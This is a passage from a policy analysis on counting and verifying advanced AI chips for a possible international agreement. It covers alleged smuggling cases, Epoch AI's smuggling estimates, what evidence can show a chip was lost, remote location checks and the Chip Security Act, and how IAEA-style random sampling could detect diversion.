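Two counts of Megaspeed's hardware disagree by much more than ordinary losses can explain. If staff had removed 5% of the 136,000 chips as faulty, that would account for only 6,800. Record errors, at the guessed rate of 16 chips per 100,000 a year, would account for about 22.

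It does not prove that any chip went to China, or that anybody diverted one. Nobody has published the serial numbers, so nobody outside the investigation can say which chips are missing. The 50,000 are like the 300 chips missing from the example ledger on the first day, before anyone had looked in the spares store across the road, so they are not yet unreconciled in the sense an agreement would need. But a chip in a warehouse is much easier to find and show to an inspector than plutonium dust in a glovebox, and a year after Nvidia promised another visit, the public still has no explanation, though investigators may have one they are keeping confidential.

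The case also suggests how many missing chips a supplier might tolerate. *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), the account by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports Teter indicating that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. The gap at Megaspeed is a thousand times larger. Tolerating 50 missing chips may be sensible for a customer with 100,000, but 50 would be a quarter of the chips held by a customer with 200.

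Teter also said he directed the block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, whereas the government's joint statement dates it to June. A later block covered a wider network of companies, but Nvidia may not have passed it on to the manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia. An agreement that bound chipmakers but not server makers would have the same problem.

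### Theft and the Super Micro prosecutions

Ordinary theft looks small next to these numbers. In November 2026 thieves hijacked a shipment worth $11.4 million in California. At $31,250 per H100, the price used in the cost estimate for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, that would buy about 365 chips, less than 1% of the gap at Megaspeed. A hijacking also tends to produce a police report and an insurance claim, so an operator could record the chips as a documented loss. But a stolen chip, unlike a shredded one, still works, so a registry should keep its serial number on a watch list in case it turns up in someone else's server.

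Smugglers can move far more chips than robbers because they buy the chips. The order, invoice and delivery all look normal, and the chips go missing only after the sale. The Department of Justice says that under the current administration, US authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars.

The largest of these cases concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors have charged several people who worked there, including an executive, with diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. They allege that the servers went to a front company, unnamed in the indictment, that had far too little space to store or use them, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They also allege that the people behind the scheme showed inspectors substitute equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion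 bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, if half were B200s.

Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of this. They say $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, which would be about 16,000 chips at the same average price. Epoch interprets other passages of the indictment to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion arrived. No court has tested these claims yet, but an indictment is stronger evidence than a gap between customs records and site visits.

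The front company appears not to be Megaspeed, because the two had different suppliers, so their cases can be added together. Combined, they account for 130,000 of the roughly 159,000 chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. The other ten cases range from six chips, carried by a college student, to about 10,000. A plea deal in one of these cases, involving 1,776 H100s, supports the belief that the chips reached China.

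The quantities found in trade records are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or some 430 chips at the H100 price above. C4ADS considers this total almost certainly too low. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into larger contracts. If the prosecutors are right about Super Micro, that scheme moved hardware worth nearly 200 times as much as the 50 shipments.

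### Estimating the smuggling that nobody caught

The public cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists found. To estimate the total, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, separately estimated how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many were sold to buyers in China, then blended the two estimates. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

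The estimate of chips leaving starts with the alleged diversions, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total in case some allegations are false or some chips never arrived, then divides it by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. A rough version of the calculation shows that the division has the largest effect. Epoch assumes that Super Micro's employees diverted between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers, and the midpoint is about 106,000 H100-equivalents. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero, and half of the alleged amount is about 56,000. The ten smaller cases add 28,000, which brings the sum to 190,000. Epoch's typical discount of 20% for inaccurate reporting reduces this to about 150,000.

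If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total is four times 150,000, or 600,000. If only a tenth is detected, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80% is, it is 190,000. Epoch instead ran thousands of random draws and got a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone can therefore account for nearly all of that interval.

Epoch's median for the detection rate is about 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, although a note to the same report gives an upper end of 60%. It derived the rate partly from studies of other crimes, such as tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which is. Epoch argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in old invoices. That makes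 sense for a scheme run through companies with bank accounts. But nobody has measured a detection rate for chips, and it probably varies between schemes. A $2.5 billion scheme should be easier to notice than a suitcase of chips, and if the authorities have found most of the big schemes, dividing their total by 25% overestimates what they missed. The estimate could also be too low, because other large cases may be under investigation now. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before the public heard of it.

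Epoch's estimate of chips sold starts with vendors in China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal and some sellers advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be from 204 to 12,000. The geometric means of those ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give about 120,000 chips a year. Epoch then adds a share for chips whose final user arranges the import without a vendor, and allows for larger sales in mid-2025. The US had by then banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in that period.

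This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two results are close, but this gives limited reassurance because both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations and may count some of the same chips. The blend's lower limit, 290,000, is higher than that of either method because Epoch averaged the two sets of draws. Averaging narrows the interval this much only if the methods' errors are unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's 90% interval.

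Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's, but the ranges overlap. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, extended their estimate to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
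| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on computing power, because Epoch assumes that smugglers carried more of the newer models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method and several of its ranges for the Chinese market. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

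The public allegations also depend heavily on one unresolved case. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips account for 111,000 H100-equivalents, about 40% of Epoch's list. If the census found them all in warehouses, the list would shrink to about 170,000, well below the lower end of Epoch's range for the total.

Epoch's estimate covers chips that physically entered China in breach of American law, which is a different category from chips missing under a treaty. A smuggled H100 may be running in an ordinary data centre in Shanghai whose staff know its serial number. If China joined an agreement, the owner could declare the chip. Chinese law gives the owner little reason to hide it, but a declaration would reveal to American investigators which supplier sold it, and the owner might fear sanctions. An agreement could bar the use of declarations as evidence in export-control cases. American prosecutors might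 object, but without some such protection, the owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to declare them.

### How much of the world's stock has a known owner?

An agreement would have to list every advanced AI chip in the world, not only those smuggled to China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, uses Epoch's data on chip owners to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in Chinese hands and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They judged this figure rather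 than calculating it.

The units are called chips, but the figures fit H100-equivalents better. Epoch describes its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, or 19 to 26 million if the 3% is rounded. It also describes nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal Chinese stock of about 1.2 million, close to the 1.12 million in the owner data. If the unit is the H100-equivalent, a million unaccounted for could be a million H100s or about 400,000 B200s, and in the second case an inspector would have fewer objects to look for.

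The match with China's legal stock also suggests that the owner data count the smuggled chips elsewhere. They may be among the 3.36 million, or listed under the company that first bought them. Adding the estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips to the estimate of a million unaccounted for would therefore probably count some chips twice.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always mean knowing where it is. Megaspeed is a known owner, for example, but the location of many of its chips is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million untraced chips as an approximate limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit would hold only if the owners of the other 19 million still had their chips and none of them was hiding a cluster. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres had identified buildings that house 15% of the world's stock, or about 3 million chips. The catalogue includes only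 large sites that can be confirmed from satellite pictures and public documents, so a government with access to company records should be able to locate many more chips.

The worldwide total is uncertain as well, because the chipmakers don't publish complete counts, though Amazon has disclosed the volume of one of its chips. Epoch AI models Cambricon's output from its revenue and combines analysts' estimates to get Huawei's. Its Nvidia estimate starts with 2022 shipments, so it leaves out A100s from 2020 and 2021. A 5% error in the total would be a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten believe are unaccounted for.

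Sales figures would be little help in locating chips. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue, about $23.6 billion, to customers in Singapore, but less than 2% of its shipments by value went there, according to the Senate Finance Committee. Customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices. Nvidia has since started reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, so revenue from chips in a Malaysian data centre would be counted under the country where the centre's owner is based. An agreement would need shipping records, including those of server makers, and records of every later sale.

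### Starting the books

A government that joined an agreement would probably declare the chips it knew about. Any chips it left out would never show up as missing, just like a delivery that nobody enters in the register.

Suppose the agreement covered 20.2 million registered chips and inspectors failed to reconcile 30 in every 100,000 each year, as in the example ledger. About 6,000 chips a year would then go unreconciled worldwide. A million chips missing from the opening declarations would be about 165 times as many, and a better annual count would not find them.

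Inspectors could look for missing chips in other ways, but these work mainly where many chips are in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, from its cooling equipment, unless someone has tried to hide it. In one test, an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container with an ordinary air conditioner. A million could therefore be in 100 buildings that a satellite would probably detect, or in 10,000 containers that it would not. The harm they could do depends on how many of them one owner could connect.

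The problem should at least stop growing if the agreement tracks new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. They consider tracking feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they use. Chips that were already missing could keep working for years, though. If they failed at 0.82% a year, the rate at which the Delta supercomputer replaced its H100s, 96% would still be working after five years. Even at 5% a year, 77% would be.

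The opening inventory for any agreement would therefore be uncertain by roughly a million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world's stock. Negotiators could reduce this uncertainty by delaying the first balance until inspectors had compared the declarations with factory shipping records, but a long delay would give owners more time to hide chips.

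## What evidence could show that a missing chip was lost and not diverted?

After an agreement's opening inventory, operators would report losses such as failed boards, stolen crates and burned servers. Inspectors who accepted every report would give diverters an easy excuse, but rejecting them all would make suspects of honest operators. For each claimed loss, inspectors would need to know what the evidence establishes and who could have faked it.

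Which evidence of a loss could have been faked depends on who is diverting the chips. If an employee is stealing them, the company's records and the police are probably reliable. If the company is diverting them, its logs are suspect, but the police and customs may still be honest. A government that diverts chips may control all of these sources, leaving inspectors with only foreign records and what they see themselves.

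Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries in much the same way, and argues that the hardware used to police AI agreements should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof. That standard suits loss reports too. A diverter can always fake some evidence, but the fake should conflict with evidence the diverter doesn't control.

### The broken chip and its paperwork

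The best evidence that a chip failed is the chip itself. Anybody can copy or swap the printed label on its board, but the processor's electronic identity is much harder to copy. A chip with faulty memory may still start up far enough for inspectors to read that identity. If the chip won't power on, they would have to compare the board with photographs they took or marks they recorded while it worked.

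Shredding destroys both kinds of identity. Fragments might show that they came from about 42 boards, but not which 42, so an inspector has to read each chip's identity before shredding. A contractor's certificate is weaker evidence, since the operator pays the contractor. Inspectors could watch by video instead of travelling, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) warns that an operator can stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

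If an operator says it returned a chip to the maker, inspectors can ask the maker to confirm it. The operator's return request doesn't show that the chip was sent. A receipt from the maker is better evidence, provided the maker's staff read the serial number off the board when it arrived. The maker has a reason to check, because it loses money if it replaces a chip that never comes back. But the receipt doesn't show whether the chip was broken or where the maker sent it next. The maker may not be independent either, because it and the operator may answer to the same government, as Huawei and a Chinese data centre do, or Nvidia and an American one.

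Error logs from before the failure are easy to forge, because the operator keeps them. Even genuine logs are weak evidence, since the Delta supercomputer's chips logged hundreds or thousands of critical errors for each chip that staff replaced. Logs would be more useful if the machine sent each entry off-site as soon as it was recorded. An operator would then have to plan a fake failure in advance, instead of inventing one after inspectors noticed that a chip was missing.

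A police report shows only that someone reported a theft. An insurance payment is somewhat stronger evidence because the insurer had money at stake, though it may have checked the shipment's value and not the serial numbers. An operator could still sell the chips, stage a burglary and collect the insurance. Camera footage, damage to the building and a list of serial numbers filed within a day or two would make this fraud harder.

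Customs records can show that chips entered a country but are poor evidence that they stayed. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says smuggled chips usually pass through a third country such as Malaysia. They enter legally, and a shell company then relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A carrier's records would help more if inspectors had counted the chips and sealed the container before it left.

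### Remote checks of identity and location

Recent AI chips contain a secret key, and the maker certifies a matching public key. To check a chip, a server sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so an operator can't replay an old answer. A valid signature shows that this particular chip is working and connected at that moment.

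The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. If the signed reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within 750 km of the server. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there or anywhere further north. It is probably much closer than 750 km, because signals in optical fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables don't run straight.

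An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence of where the chip is, while a slow one is almost no evidence. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 150 km to its maximum possible distance from the server, unless the server can safely subtract a known minimum computing time. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key, which would let a computer in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

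The method needs trusted servers near the chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer quotes another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper scheme covers fewer places or uses existing servers, as a demonstration on H100s did with servers from Google. The highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, equals the price of 400 H100s.

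For an agreement, precision matters more than cost. American export rules mostly concern which country a chip is in, but inspectors would want to know which building. Moving a chip 20 km adds about 0.2 milliseconds to its reply time, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Inspectors could put their own server inside the data centre, but if the time the chip takes to sign its reply varied by a tenth of a millisecond, the limit on its distance would be uncertain by 15 km. Remote checks can show that a chip hasn't gone abroad, but inspectors would still need seals, cameras and visits to show that it hasn't moved to a nearby building.

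A chip may stop replying because it failed, because thieves took it, or because somebody switched it off, unplugged a network cable or moved it to a secret site. If staff at a site of 100,000 chips remove 2,000 boards a year, five or six stop replying on an average day even without any diversion. Avellar also notes that the method shows little during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are plugged in. The warehouse explanation for the gap at Megaspeed could not be tested this way until the chips were switched on.

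The last successful check is still useful because it limits when the chip could have disappeared. Daily checks narrow that period to one day, compared with a year for an annual inventory, so inspectors can ask for that day's camera footage, gate records and shipping papers. Avellar suggests running cheap delay checks on every chip and adding a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

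### Missing chips that turn up again

Later evidence can also disprove a claimed loss. If an operator reports that it shredded a chip and the chip later signs a challenge, the report was false. A matching serial number printed on a chip in a repair shop is weaker evidence, because somebody may have copied the label. The evidence must also contradict the reported cause of loss. Finding a chip in a stranger's server contradicts a report that it sank in the Pacific, but is consistent with a report that it was stolen.

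Honest mistakes happen too, as Ukraine's mistaken loss reports showed, so a single reappearance should start an inquiry before anybody makes an accusation.

If a chip never turns up, that is only weak evidence that it was lost, since a diverter would keep it off any network that inspectors can query. But a diverter who falsely reports chips as lost risks being caught for as long as the chips work. If each diverted chip independently had a 5% chance of surfacing in a given year, the chance that at least one of a hundred would surface that year would be 99.4%. The risk would be lower for a diverter who kept all hundred in one hidden building, where inspectors would probably find all of them or none.

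### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already does some of this. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as an optional service for spotting overheating and faults, and stressed that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use it. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the records feed audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and other server data to assess whether chips are where they should be.

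Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is roughly 1% of the world's stock. The new requirement doesn't apply to American data centres, or to foreign companies that use their chips themselves. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after shipment. One American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the new export rules could slow sales to properly vetted customers. The supplier said it would adopt the tool if this helped them get approval.

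The tool also has technical gaps. Nvidia says it runs integrity checks daily or on demand, but only the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, support the signed checks. The tool can monitor H100s without signatures, and Nvidia doesn't list the older A100 as supported. The signatures Nvidia describes cover the chip's firmware and settings, not the error readings that would support a claim of failure. Customers can read the source code of the program they install, which should reassure some of them. But the system relies on certificates from Nvidia, and a rival government might suspect that Washington could order the company to certify a fake.

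The Chip Security Act would put checks of this kind into American law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it. As of 5 December, the final text had not appeared and the Act was not law.

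The version in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would accept regular on-site audits as well as tracking, though it is often described as a tracking law. A company headquartered in the United States could instead vouch for its own chips if it kept control of their operation, repair and disposal. This version doesn't cover chips inside the United States, and it doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches or physical changes to chips.

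One clause of the Chip Security Act covers chips that don't reply. It would let the department require a report when a check fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted a chip, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, estimates that the Act would create work for ten staff. They would have to read these reports as well as write regulations and process licences. If foreign sites held a million covered chips and removed 2% a year, 20,000 would stop replying each year, or 2,000 for each staff member.

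The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill. SIA (2026) calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could damage trust in American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable at scale and that adversaries can easily fool systems that rely on chips to report their own location.

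The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already work on H100s. It calls the demand for global-scale testing before any deployment a "Catch-22" and says on-site audits would work for data centres with no outside connection. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

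The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak now that Nvidia requires a version of it. The security objection is stronger, since any program that reports to a foreign server gives hackers another target. Avellar argues that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, provided it makes cheating more expensive. That argument is persuasive when applied to smugglers, who want a profit, but less so when applied to a government that would pay a great deal to hide 10,000 chips.

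### Which claims can inspectors verify?

The table ranks common claims from easiest to hardest to verify, assuming that the government of the inspected country might be helping the operator.

| Claimed loss | Best evidence | Who controls the evidence | Can inspectors verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed chip, kept on site | The chip, with its electronic identity | Inspectors, once they have it | Yes |
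| Scrapped chip, with a witness | Identity read just before shredding | Inspectors | Yes |
| Chip returned to its maker | Receipt, and the board at an inspected depot | Maker | Yes, if inspectors can visit the depot |
| Theft | Footage, police report, insurance payment | Operator, police, insurer | Partly; the chips' location is unverifiable |
| Fire | Remains, and the last remote check | Operator, fire service | Partly; which chips burned is often unverifiable |
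| Scrapped chip, no witness | Certificate, photographs, error logs | Operator and its contractor | Unverifiable |
| Container lost at sea | Carrier's report and cargo list | Carrier and sender | Unverifiable, unless inspectors sealed the container |
| Chip that stopped replying, with no explanation | Last remote check | Operator and whoever runs the check | Unverifiable |

A fire leaves more evidence than a shipwreck. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, hotter than most building fires, so inspectors may be able to count the processors in the ash. But a diverter could replace the working boards with dead ones before starting the fire. A remote check on the morning of the fire would make this riskier, because the diverter would have only hours to make the swap.

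A carrier can confirm that a container went overboard, but not whether it held 500 working chips or 500 scrapped ones. Inspectors could count the chips and seal the container before it sailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before any move, which would give them time to do so.

### Who should have to prove it?

Operators are in the best position to prove a loss. They have the broken board, the logs and the camera footage, and can decide in advance to keep them. An inspector can't prove that a chip reported lost at sea isn't there. If inspectors had to disprove each claim, a diverter would do best to choose a story that nobody can check.

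But some honest operators will have no proof, perhaps because the fire that destroyed the chips also destroyed the records. Strict rules might also tempt a manager who has mislaid a chip to forge a certificate for it.

The case of Iraq shows the danger of treating missing proof as evidence of guilt. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed part of its stock that summer, and for years inspectors could not confirm what had happened to it. The United States and its allies cited unaccounted-for weapons when they invaded in 2003. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991.

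A sensible agreement would separate the decision to close a chip's case from the decision to accuse a government. The operator would have to supply evidence before a chip counted as a documented loss. Without that evidence, the chip would remain unreconciled and count towards the tolerance, but the operator would not have to admit wrongdoing. To allege a breach, the accuser would need evidence beyond the missing chip, such as a broken seal or a chip that turned up after its reported destruction.

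Foster wants to go further and plans to propose a law next year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. If that worked, a diverted chip would be much less useful, and it would matter less whether an operator could prove a loss. But a licence requirement that can stop a chip from working is close to the kill switch that the current bill avoids, and few governments would buy chips that another government could turn off.

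The amount of proof required could also depend on how many chips are missing. An operator's signed statement might be enough for one board, while a missing rack of 72 chips should require physical remains or an independent witness. But a patient diverter would then report one broken board at a time, each with a plausible log and a certificate.

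## How could a statistical test tell ordinary losses from diversion?

No single report of a lost or failed chip would look suspicious, so inspectors would have to look at many chips together. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips, which tests whether the register is accurate. They could also compare the number of losses an operator reports with the number normally expected. The random checks are much more sensitive, because nobody knows the normal failure rate precisely enough.

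### Checking serial numbers at random

Suppose a register lists N chips and d of them are missing. An inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip. How large must n be for the inspector to pick at least one missing chip?

The easiest way to work this out is to follow the missing chips. The first one escapes the sample with probability (N − n)/N, which is 1 − n/N. If it escapes, the next one does so with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), which is slightly lower, and so on for all d chips. The chance that they all escape is therefore a little less than (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors accept a chance b of missing them all, they can set this equal to b and solve for n:

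n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

IAEA (1982), the agency's statistical manual for inspectors, derives the same formula and applies it to a store of 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each. Diverting 1,500 kg would empty 75 of them, and checking 470 containers would find at least one empty one with 95% probability.

For a register of 100,000 chips and a 5% chance of missing them all, the formula gives:

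| Missing chips | Checks needed | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 30 | 9,500 | 9.5% |
| 16 | 17,000 | 17% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

The number of checks needed is close to 3N/d, except in the bottom rows. Inspectors who want to detect a diversion half as large must do about twice as many checks.

The checks also interrupt work. Baker assumes, cautiously, that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 2,950 checks would reduce the site's yearly computing time by 0.8%, and 17,000 checks would reduce it by 4.7%.

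A diverter who knew that inspectors planned to do 2,950 checks could take 16 chips instead of 100, and the inspectors would then have only a 38% chance of noticing. But the chips stay missing, and each new random sample gives the inspectors another chance to notice. If they draw a new sample every quarter, the chance rises to 85% by the end of the year.

Spreading the diversion over many sites doesn't help the diverter either. Suppose the 100,000 chips are at ten sites of equal size and inspectors check 295 chips at each. If somebody takes 100 chips from one site, the chance of escaping detection is 5%. If they take ten from each site, the chance is 74% at any one site, but the chance of escaping at all ten is 0.74^10, which is again 5%. The IAEA proves this in general, and finds that a game-theory analysis, in which the diverter picks the best possible strategy, gives almost the same sample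 sizes. The result depends on inspectors sampling every site at the same rate.

The IAEA's version of the formula also allows for items of different value. If an agreement aimed to detect a loss of 100 H100-equivalents, inspectors would check about 1% of the A100s, 3% of the H100s and 7% of the B200s, because a diverter needs fewer of the faster chips to reach that total.

The IAEA's planning rule counts a single missing item as a detection, which would cause false alarms at an honest data centre. A sample of 2,950 chips would include about nine of the 300 missing from the example ledger on the first day. Even after the search, it would have a 59% chance of including at least one of the 30 still unreconciled. The inspectors could instead raise an alarm only when at least five chips in the sample stay unreconciled. With that threshold, they would need about 7,000 checks instead of 2,950 to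 tell 30 unreconciled chips from 130 with about a 5% chance of error in each direction.

### What Shavit and Baker proposed

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a sampling scheme to find forbidden training runs. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it was training at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of an owner's chips. They would check that each serial number matches the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. They would then read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but expects most attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector could see. Owners who don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the selected chips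 to a neutral site.

For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a run of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit calculates that 771 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within a month. A run of that size would occupy 314 H100s for a year. Putting d = 314 and b = 0.1 into the formula above gives 731 checks, and inspectors need about 5% more because some chips would not have saved a fingerprint that month. Catching a run about 13 times larger takes only 60 checks, because it uses more chips. Running for longer with fewer chips hardly helps the owner, because inspectors then have more chances to examine each chip.

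Several owners could each contribute a few chips to one forbidden run, and a government could force them to. Shavit would deal with this by treating the world's stock as if it had one owner. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 (30 million H100-equivalents in total), catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. If an inspector can do 1,000 checks a year, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. For the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data on chip owners, the same calculation gives about 156,000 checks a year.

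Baker focuses on the register. Inspectors would give a site a random list of serial numbers and ask to see those chips. To find unregistered chips, they would count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers on some of them. They would also watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it. A warehouse might say that a requested chip had left the day before, so Baker suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it.

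Baker estimated that 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation, assuming 2.5 billion chips in the world and a violation that used 10,000 to 100,000 of them. At 20.2 million chips, the same formula gives about 4,700 checks to detect 10,000 missing chips and 465,000 to detect 100. Those 465,000 checks would cover only about 2% of the stock, but they would take 465 inspectors at Shavit's rate.

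### Checking that a chip is genuine

The sampling formula assumes that an inspector who selects a diverted chip will notice the diversion. That holds if the slot is empty, but not if the operator has put something else there. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981) describe this problem at uranium fuel plants in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*. They concluded that inspectors with enough samples would catch large shortfalls in individual items. Small shortfalls spread over many items were much harder to detect, and after a certain point in the production line inspectors probably could not detect them without extra measures such as surveillance.

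An operator could do the same with chips by replacing H100s with A100s and copying the labels. Each swap frees about two-thirds of an H100-equivalent, so a diverter would need 150 swaps to gain 100 H100-equivalents. If the inspectors' check always exposed a swap, about 2,000 checks would find at least one with 95% probability. If it exposed only one swap in ten, they would need about 20,000. If they read only the printed labels, they would find nothing even if they checked all 100,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore learn more from thoroughly checking a smaller number of chips, by having each chip sign a challenge with its secret key and examining its board, than from reading a large number of labels.

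### When the operator's figures are false

The operator of a nuclear plant supplies both the books and the inventory count, so a dishonest operator can make them agree. The IAEA's manual has an example that ignores measurement error. A plant starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should hold 700, but somebody has taken 100. MUF is 100 if the operator reports the 600 units that are left, but zero if the operator reports 700.

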